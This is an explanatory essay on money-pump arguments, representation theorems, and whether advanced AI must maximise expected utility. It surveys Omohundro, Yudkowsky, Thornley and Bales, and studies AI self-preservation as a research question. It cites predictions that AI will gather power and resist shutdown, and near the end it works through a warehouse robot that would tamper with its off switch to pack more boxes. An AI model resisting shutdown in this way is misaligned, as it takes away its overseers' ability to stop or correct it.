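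| | Apple | Pear | The shopper buys | Cost | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 1 apple, 2 pears | $5 | $4 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 2 apples, 1 pear | $5 | $4 |

On Monday a trader sells the shopper Monday's basket for $5 and buys Tuesday's basket on the market for $4. On Tuesday the trader sells the shopper that basket for $5 and buys Monday's for $4. Overall, the trader has bought and sold the same fruit and made $2. The shopper could have bought the same two baskets for $2 less by buying them in the opposite order.

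In general, suppose that we have a finite list of purchases, and that on day t the prices are pₜ and the shopper buys the basket xₜ. A trader can sell the shopper these baskets while buying them in a different order. The data contain a money pump if some reordering makes a profit, and satisfy *cyclical monotonicity* if none does. A utility function U gives a *quasilinear* explanation of the data if, on every day, the shopper's basket maximises

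U(x) − pₜ · x,

where pₜ · x is the cost of basket x at that day's prices. The shopper's satisfaction is thus the value of the goods, measured in money, minus what they cost.

> A finite list of purchases contains no money pump if and only if some utility function gives a quasilinear explanation of it.

To see why a shopper of this kind can't be pumped, let A be Monday's basket and B Tuesday's. Choosing A on Monday, when it cost $1 more than B, would require U(A) to be at least 1 greater than U(B). Choosing B on Tuesday would require U(B) to be at least 1 greater than U(A), and both can't be true. The same reasoning works for longer lists, because every extra dollar the shopper spends on one basket instead of another has to be matched by extra utility, and these utility differences sum to zero around a cycle.

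For the other direction, we try to assign each basket a number so that every pair of baskets satisfies these inequalities. If no such numbers exist, some of the inequalities form a cycle that can't be satisfied, and that cycle is a money pump. Lanier and colleagues credit the equivalence to Browning (1989) and Brown and Calsamiglia (2007). They also prove that the most a trader could make equals the least utility the shopper could have wasted across all quasilinear utility functions. In the example, both are $2.

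This exact match depends on including money in the preferences from the start. The utility function measures goods in dollars, and a dollar is worth the same on every day. Without that assumption, a sensible shopper can fail the test. Suppose a student with only $1 left buys one coffee at $1 the day before payday, then buys two at $2 each on payday. They could have bought the same three coffees for $1 less by buying two on the first day and one on the second, so the data contain a money pump. Yet on both days they bought as much coffee as they could afford, which maximises an ordinary utility function within their budget. Lanier and colleagues note that cyclical monotonicity is stricter than the generalised axiom of revealed preference, the usual test of utility maximisation in consumer theory.

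This kind of money pump also differs from Mr S.'s because the student doesn't pay to get back something they already had, and may have had no way of buying more coffee on the cheaper day. The theorem involves no lotteries, so U need not be related to expected utility. Because the theorem covers only a finite list of purchases, a shopper can pass the test while having gaps in their preferences between baskets they have never had to choose between.

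### Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem

Two other theorems often appear in the same lists, although neither mentions a loss. Savage's theorem is about preferences between acts, such as taking an umbrella, whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. If the preferences satisfy his axioms, which include completeness and transitivity, there are probabilities for the states and utilities for the outcomes such that expected utility ranks the acts as the agent does. The Bolker–Jeffrey theorem starts with preferences between propositions, such as "it rains and I have an umbrella". Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, describes Bolker's theorem as a foundation for evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by how good the agent would expect things to be on learning that they had performed it. Both are representation theorems, so, as with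 the VNM theorem, a separate argument is needed for each axiom to show that agents who violate it can be exploited.

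## Judging the claim that advanced AI must maximise expected utility

Since 2007, writers on the risks of advanced AI have used the stronger claim to predict how future systems will behave. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley sets out their argument roughly as follows:

1. Theorems show that any agent whose preferences expected utility cannot represent is liable to follow dominated plans.
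2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated plans.
3. So expected utility will represent the preferences of sufficiently advanced AI systems.

Writers usually add that such systems are likely to pursue goals, gather resources and power, and resist being shut down or having their goals changed. If the argument worked, we could predict a good deal about machines nobody has built yet, without knowing how they work inside.

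### Omohundro's derivation from vulnerabilities

The argument seems to begin with Steve Omohundro, whose company, Self-Aware Systems, was trying to build software that could improve itself. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), Omohundro noted that von Neumann and later theorists had started from axioms, and that it is hard to argue that an AI system with a complicated history will obey any particular list of them. He wanted to show instead that breaking the axioms leaves an agent worse off. He defined a vulnerability as something that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit by the agent's own standards.

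Omohundro's first example is someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and who therefore keeps driving in circles. He also described a bird that attacked its reflection in a car bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. Evolution removes such weaknesses only in situations that animals encounter, and the bird's ancestors had little exposure to car bumpers. Omohundro argued that a self-improving system would consider all possible situations in advance and try to remove any vulnerability it found.

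Omohundro listed three kinds of choice in which an agent can be vulnerable. Its preferences between guaranteed outcomes may be circular, or it may accept losing combinations of bets, either when the odds are known, as in roulette, or when they are unknown, as in a horse race. He said that an agent with none of these vulnerabilities must behave as an expected-utility maximiser. A month later, in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, Omohundro (2007) described the danger of "resource loss with no benefit" as the basic content of the expected utility theorem.

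In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) predicts that self-improvement will make systems converge on a design based on von Neumann's work. Thornley finds that the paper's derivation omits two of the four axioms. One is completeness, which Omohundro misses by assuming that preferences without cycles rank all the options. For example, a driver might prefer San Francisco to Palo Alto but be unable to rank Berkeley against either. The driver would have no reason to drive in circles, but no utility function would represent their preferences.

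The other missing axiom is continuity. Omohundro bases his argument about known odds on Green's work on making book against oneself, but Green assumed continuity, along with every other axiom except independence.

*AI prediction case study 5* criticises Omohundro's predictions, pointing out that some people have no desire to improve themselves and finding no real evidence in his work that AI systems would be different. But it still describes the VNM theorem as demonstrating that any decision process other than expected-utility maximisation is exploitable.

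### Yudkowsky's pizzas, hospital and switch

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, developed the argument for a general audience in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). The essay begins with a person who pays a penny to exchange mushroom pizza for pineapple, then accepts onion, and finally goes back to mushroom. This is the standard money pump, which fails against anyone who foresees the offers.

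The essay's next example is a hospital administrator who has $100 million and cares only about how many lives it saves. If he saves as many as possible, his choices will fit a single price per life, except when an option is too large for the remaining budget. For example, he might accept every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and reject every option that costs more. If no price fits, he could save more lives by moving money from one option to another.

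Yudkowsky extends this to an administrator who values children's lives and old people's lives differently. Either his choices fit some rate of exchange between the two, or he could save more people in one group without saving fewer in the other. This argument requires options that he can divide finely. Suppose a single grant can save ten children, ten old people, or four of each. If he saves four of each, he can't save more people in one group without saving fewer in the other. But no rate of exchange makes this the best option, because four of each are worth at most as much as eight people from the group that counts for more, and he could save ten. Even when a rate fits his choices, it describes only the spending he chose, and he may have had no ranking of the other possible budgets.

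The essay argues for independence using a version of the Allais preferences. Someone prefers a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. A switch starts at A, which gives the $1 million. Its other setting, B, gives the 90 per cent chance of $5 million. The person will play only if a coin lands tails. Before the toss, they pay a penny to move the switch to B. The coin lands tails, and they pay another penny to move it back to A.

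Like Green's exchanges, this pump fails against someone who foresees the second offer. The exploiter can repair it, as with the die-and-coin pump, by starting the switch at B and asking for a penny to lock it there before the toss. But this version depends on decision-tree separability.

In a footnote, Yudkowsky describes these examples as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not as theorems. He refers readers to Wald's complete class theorem for the real argument, but says he doesn't know how to turn it into a simple demonstration. That theorem takes numerical losses as given, so it doesn't apply to an agent with preferential gaps between outcomes.

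### Is there such a thing as a coherence theorem?

Thornley's 2023 post quotes more than a dozen papers and posts that make the claim in some form. He calls a result a coherence theorem only if it states what the first premise says, and he finds that none of the theorems they cite does. The post's title drew strong objections.

Some readers replied that the VNM theorem is obviously a coherence theorem, since it shows what follows if an agent's preferences fit together in certain ways. One compared the post to denying that any theorems show perfect voting systems to be impossible. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining voters' rankings can meet all of a short list of conditions. His result is still a theorem even though the conditions are open to dispute.

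These readers are right that the VNM theorem can be called a "coherence theorem", since many people use the term for any proof that an agent who follows certain principles will have a certain property. But Thornley's objection doesn't depend on the name. He replied that people can use the term however they like, as long as they don't then use the VNM theorem to support a premise about dominated plans. The comparison with Arrow illustrates his point. Another reader noted that approval voting, in which people mark every candidate they find acceptable, falls outside Arrow's theorem. Citing Arrow to prove that *every* voting system has the same defects would be a mistake much like the one Thornley describes.

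One critic also thought that Thornley was attacking a position nobody holds, since few people would deny that a very powerful AI could violate the axioms over some trivial matter that never comes up. Thornley answered that his target is the weaker claim that every non-representable agent will follow a dominated plan in at least *some* situation. The rescue service that puts lives before money refutes this claim, because it violates continuity but never follows a dominated plan in any finite decision tree. The first premise is therefore false as stated, whether or not agents with preferential gaps can protect themselves.

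### "Irrational" and "will not occur"

A defender of the claim could replace the theorems with Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the four axioms. But Gustafsson argues that violating the axioms is irrational, whereas the claim about AI is a prediction that advanced systems won't violate them. Thornley points out that this prediction needs different premises.

| Premise about rationality | What a prediction about AI needs instead |
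|---|---|
| What is rational at a choice point depends only on what the agent can still reach | What an advanced system actually chooses depends only on what it can still reach |
| Preferences that would force irrationality in one possible situation are irrational in all | The system meets such situations, or prepares for them, and this changes its preferences |
| Knowingly paying for what one could keep for free is irrational | Something in the system's development removes the tendency to make such payments |

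The first row matters most. Gustafsson argues that a missed opportunity gives Patricia, who can't rank two careers, no reason to prefer one remaining option to another. Even if he is right, a computer program can easily record the offers it has refused and check them before accepting another. It can then follow Thornley's policy and lose nothing to the money pumps against preferential gaps. To predict that AI systems won't work this way, we need evidence about how people build and train them.

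One reader pointed out two drawbacks of the policy. It takes memory that the system might use for something better, and it assumes an agent can turn offers down, which isn't possible when a stronger agent can force the outcome.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, also separates prediction from rationality but is more optimistic about the money pump against incomplete preferences. He interprets preferences as dispositions to choose and suspects that the argument for completeness then succeeds, though he doesn't defend this in detail. He rejects the first premise because the best available argument for continuity shows only that an agent who violates it will accept an almost certain loss.

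Bales doubts that advanced systems would avoid even those losses. Suppose an AI that promotes wellbeing gives infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many people. It will pay a fixed price to remove any chance of such suffering, however small. It still isn't easy to swindle, because if someone promises it infinite value for £100, it has to consider that the person is probably lying and that spending the £100 elsewhere might give it a better chance of infinite value.

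He suggests either dropping continuity and using a model with several utilities ranked by priority, or keeping continuity as a simplifying assumption. Both are reasonable modelling choices, but neither shows that advanced AI must have the preferences the theorem describes.

### Will development remove exploitable preferences?

The second premise relies on the pressure to make AI systems more capable. Developers work to improve them, keep the ones that perform best, and may use AI to improve the next generation. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, this process should tend to remove exploitability. Bales accepts that there is some such pressure but doubts that it will make systems completely immune to exploitation.

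One reason is that successful organisations can be exploitable. Companies face fierce competition, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences like those of the three colleagues who ranked Mr S.'s contracts. Presumably the cycles rarely do much harm, or the advantages of voting outweigh it. Greater intelligence might even make consistency harder, because an agent that notices more differences between options has more preferences to reconcile. Bales cites research suggesting that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. He regards these comparisons as suggestive but not decisive.

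He then compares the benefits and drawbacks of immunity. An exploitable preference does no harm if nobody exploits it. To exploit it deliberately, a trader must know about the preference, want to use it, and have the right goods to offer. People also have easier ways to take advantage of others, such as lying, making threats or knowing more about the stock market, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect an AI system from any of these.

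Developers could instead spend the same effort making the system better at something else, such as understanding financial markets. Maximising expected utility over very detailed descriptions of the world is also computationally intractable, so a real system can at best approximate it.

A system with cyclic preferences might not want its successor to have transitive ones. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences that prefers A to C will sometimes pay to get A instead of C, which the original system would regard as paying for something worse. This is a problem for Omohundro's idea that self-improving systems will remove their own vulnerabilities, because a system judges each proposed change by its current preferences.

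Bales concludes that pressure to avoid exploitation may bring advanced systems closer to maximising expected utility, mainly in situations that they are likely to meet and that carry a real risk of exploitation. Yudkowsky similarly concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but adds that if a machine is much more intelligent than we are, we may be unable to spot where it falls short, so it may look coherent to us. Neither claim implies that the system has a complete ranking of all lotteries.

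### Does maximising expected utility rule anything out?

Even if advanced AI did maximise expected utility, we might learn very little from knowing this. In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a function that assigns 1 to the exact sequence of twitches it makes and 0 to everything else. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise concludes that coherence doesn't logically require an agent to be goal-directed in any sense that rules out some behaviour.

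Bales adds that even an agent that pays to trade in a circle counts as maximising expected utility if it values each item most when it buys it. This is the fruit-picker's defence again, except that outcomes differ by when they occur instead of by what else was on offer.

Thornley uses the same problem against the view that only an agent's outward behaviour matters. Suppose an agent keeps paying to exchange vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If it cares about flavours, it is wasting money and has a reason to stop, but if it cares about the sequence of exchanges, it may be getting exactly what it wants. We can't predict whether it will change without deciding what its preferences are about. Once we decide that, the agent can still have preferential gaps, and we need an argument that those gaps will leave it worse off.

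A defender of the claim can say that training settles what a system cares about. If developers reward a system for results, such as finished software or money earned, they will tend to select systems that don't waste effort undoing their own progress. This argument is sensible, but it relies on a fact about training that isn't in any of the theorems, and it works only to the extent that the system comes to care about those results.

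In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, defended a more limited conclusion. She argued that agents that don't maximise expected utility make choices that are worse by their own standards in at least some situations. This gives them a reason to change but doesn't guarantee that they will. Grace allows that such situations may never arise.

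This version of the argument is better, but the pressure need not lead to expected utility maximisation. Mr S. could stop losing money by giving up his cyclic preferences or by binding himself to a plan. Patricia can keep the gaps in her preferences and follow a policy that protects her. The rescue service has nothing to fix. How far the pressure pushes a system towards maximising expected utility therefore depends on which losses the system actually suffers and which remedy is easiest for it.

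Bales argues that to make useful predictions, we need to know what kinds of utility function AI systems are likely to have. To find out, we might study current systems, or argue that simple functions are more likely because they are easier to compute. Goals that cover long periods and large areas, and that are hard to satisfy fully, would give a system more reason to gather resources and avoid being shut down. Once we know what kind of goals a system has, it may matter little whether it satisfies all four axioms.

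### Designing a system with gaps

If advanced systems don't need complete preferences, designers may be able to use gaps in a system's preferences deliberately. One of Thornley's critics asked for an example of a powerful and economically useful system with such gaps. Another reader suggested three ways they could arise. Ranking every option might take too many resources, a system might learn gaps by imitating people, or its developers might train it to take a default action in unfamiliar situations.

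Thornley proposed in 2024 that incomplete preferences could keep an AI system from resisting shutdown. Suppose, for example, that a warehouse robot packs 40 boxes by noon and 80 by evening. There is a 50 per cent chance that its manager will switch it off at noon. The robot can reduce that chance to 1 per cent by interfering with the switch, but this takes time, so it would pack ten fewer boxes.

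| | Boxes if it stops at noon | Boxes if it runs until evening | Expected boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| Interferes with the switch | 30 | 70 | 69.6 |

A robot that maximises the expected number of boxes will interfere with attempts to switch it off. Making it indifferent between stopping at noon with 40 boxes and running until evening with 80 is not a reliable solution, because as soon as it could pack 81 by evening, it would prefer to keep running and might again give something up to avoid being switched off. A preferential gap is a lack of preference that can persist after such small improvements. The designer could therefore give the robot a gap between every outcome in which it stops at noon and every outcome in which it runs until evening, while it still prefers more boxes to fewer for any given stopping time.

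With only the gap, the robot may leave the switch alone, but it may also interfere, since it doesn't prefer either result. To prevent this, the designer needs a further rule, such as refusing any plan that leaves the robot with fewer boxes whichever time it stops. This rule forbids interfering that would lose the robot ten boxes in both cases. It doesn't cover a way of interfering that loses no boxes, and the designer still has to find a training method that produces these preferences and keeps them in place.

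How a system handles its gaps also affects how useful it is. John Wentworth, another writer on AI safety, suggested that an agent with gaps should trade only when it prefers the new option to what it has. Such an agent would refuse Chang's first offer to Patricia, so it would be safe from that pump. But suppose the broker offers to exchange the artist's place for the bank job, and then the bank job for the artist's place plus another $1,000. As Thornley notes, an agent following Wentworth's rule would refuse the first exchange and miss the extra $1,000. An agent that compares whole plans, as Petersen recommends, would rule out keeping its original place.

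### Testing an AI system's preferences

Researchers can directly examine the choices of existing systems, such as language models. The easiest method is to ask a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and then look for utilities that predict its answers. A good fit shows that a single set of numbers describes most of those choices. It doesn't show whether the model would lose anything in a series of trades, because the test doesn't include any trades.

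Forced choices can also hide gaps in a model's preferences, so the tester needs the small-improvement test as well. If the model still picks each of two outcomes about half the time after one has been improved, it may have a gap, or it may not have detected the improvement. Questions about guaranteed outcomes can't test independence or continuity, so the tester also needs gambles with stated probabilities.

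To measure exploitability, the tester has to announce a full series of offers, let the model accept or refuse each one, and compare what it ends up with to what it would have had by refusing them all. The upfront money pump would suit a model whose answers form a cycle. The tester should also make similar offers with outcomes that the model ranks consistently. If the model pays just as often for these, it has probably misunderstood the offers, and its payments are little evidence of its preferences.
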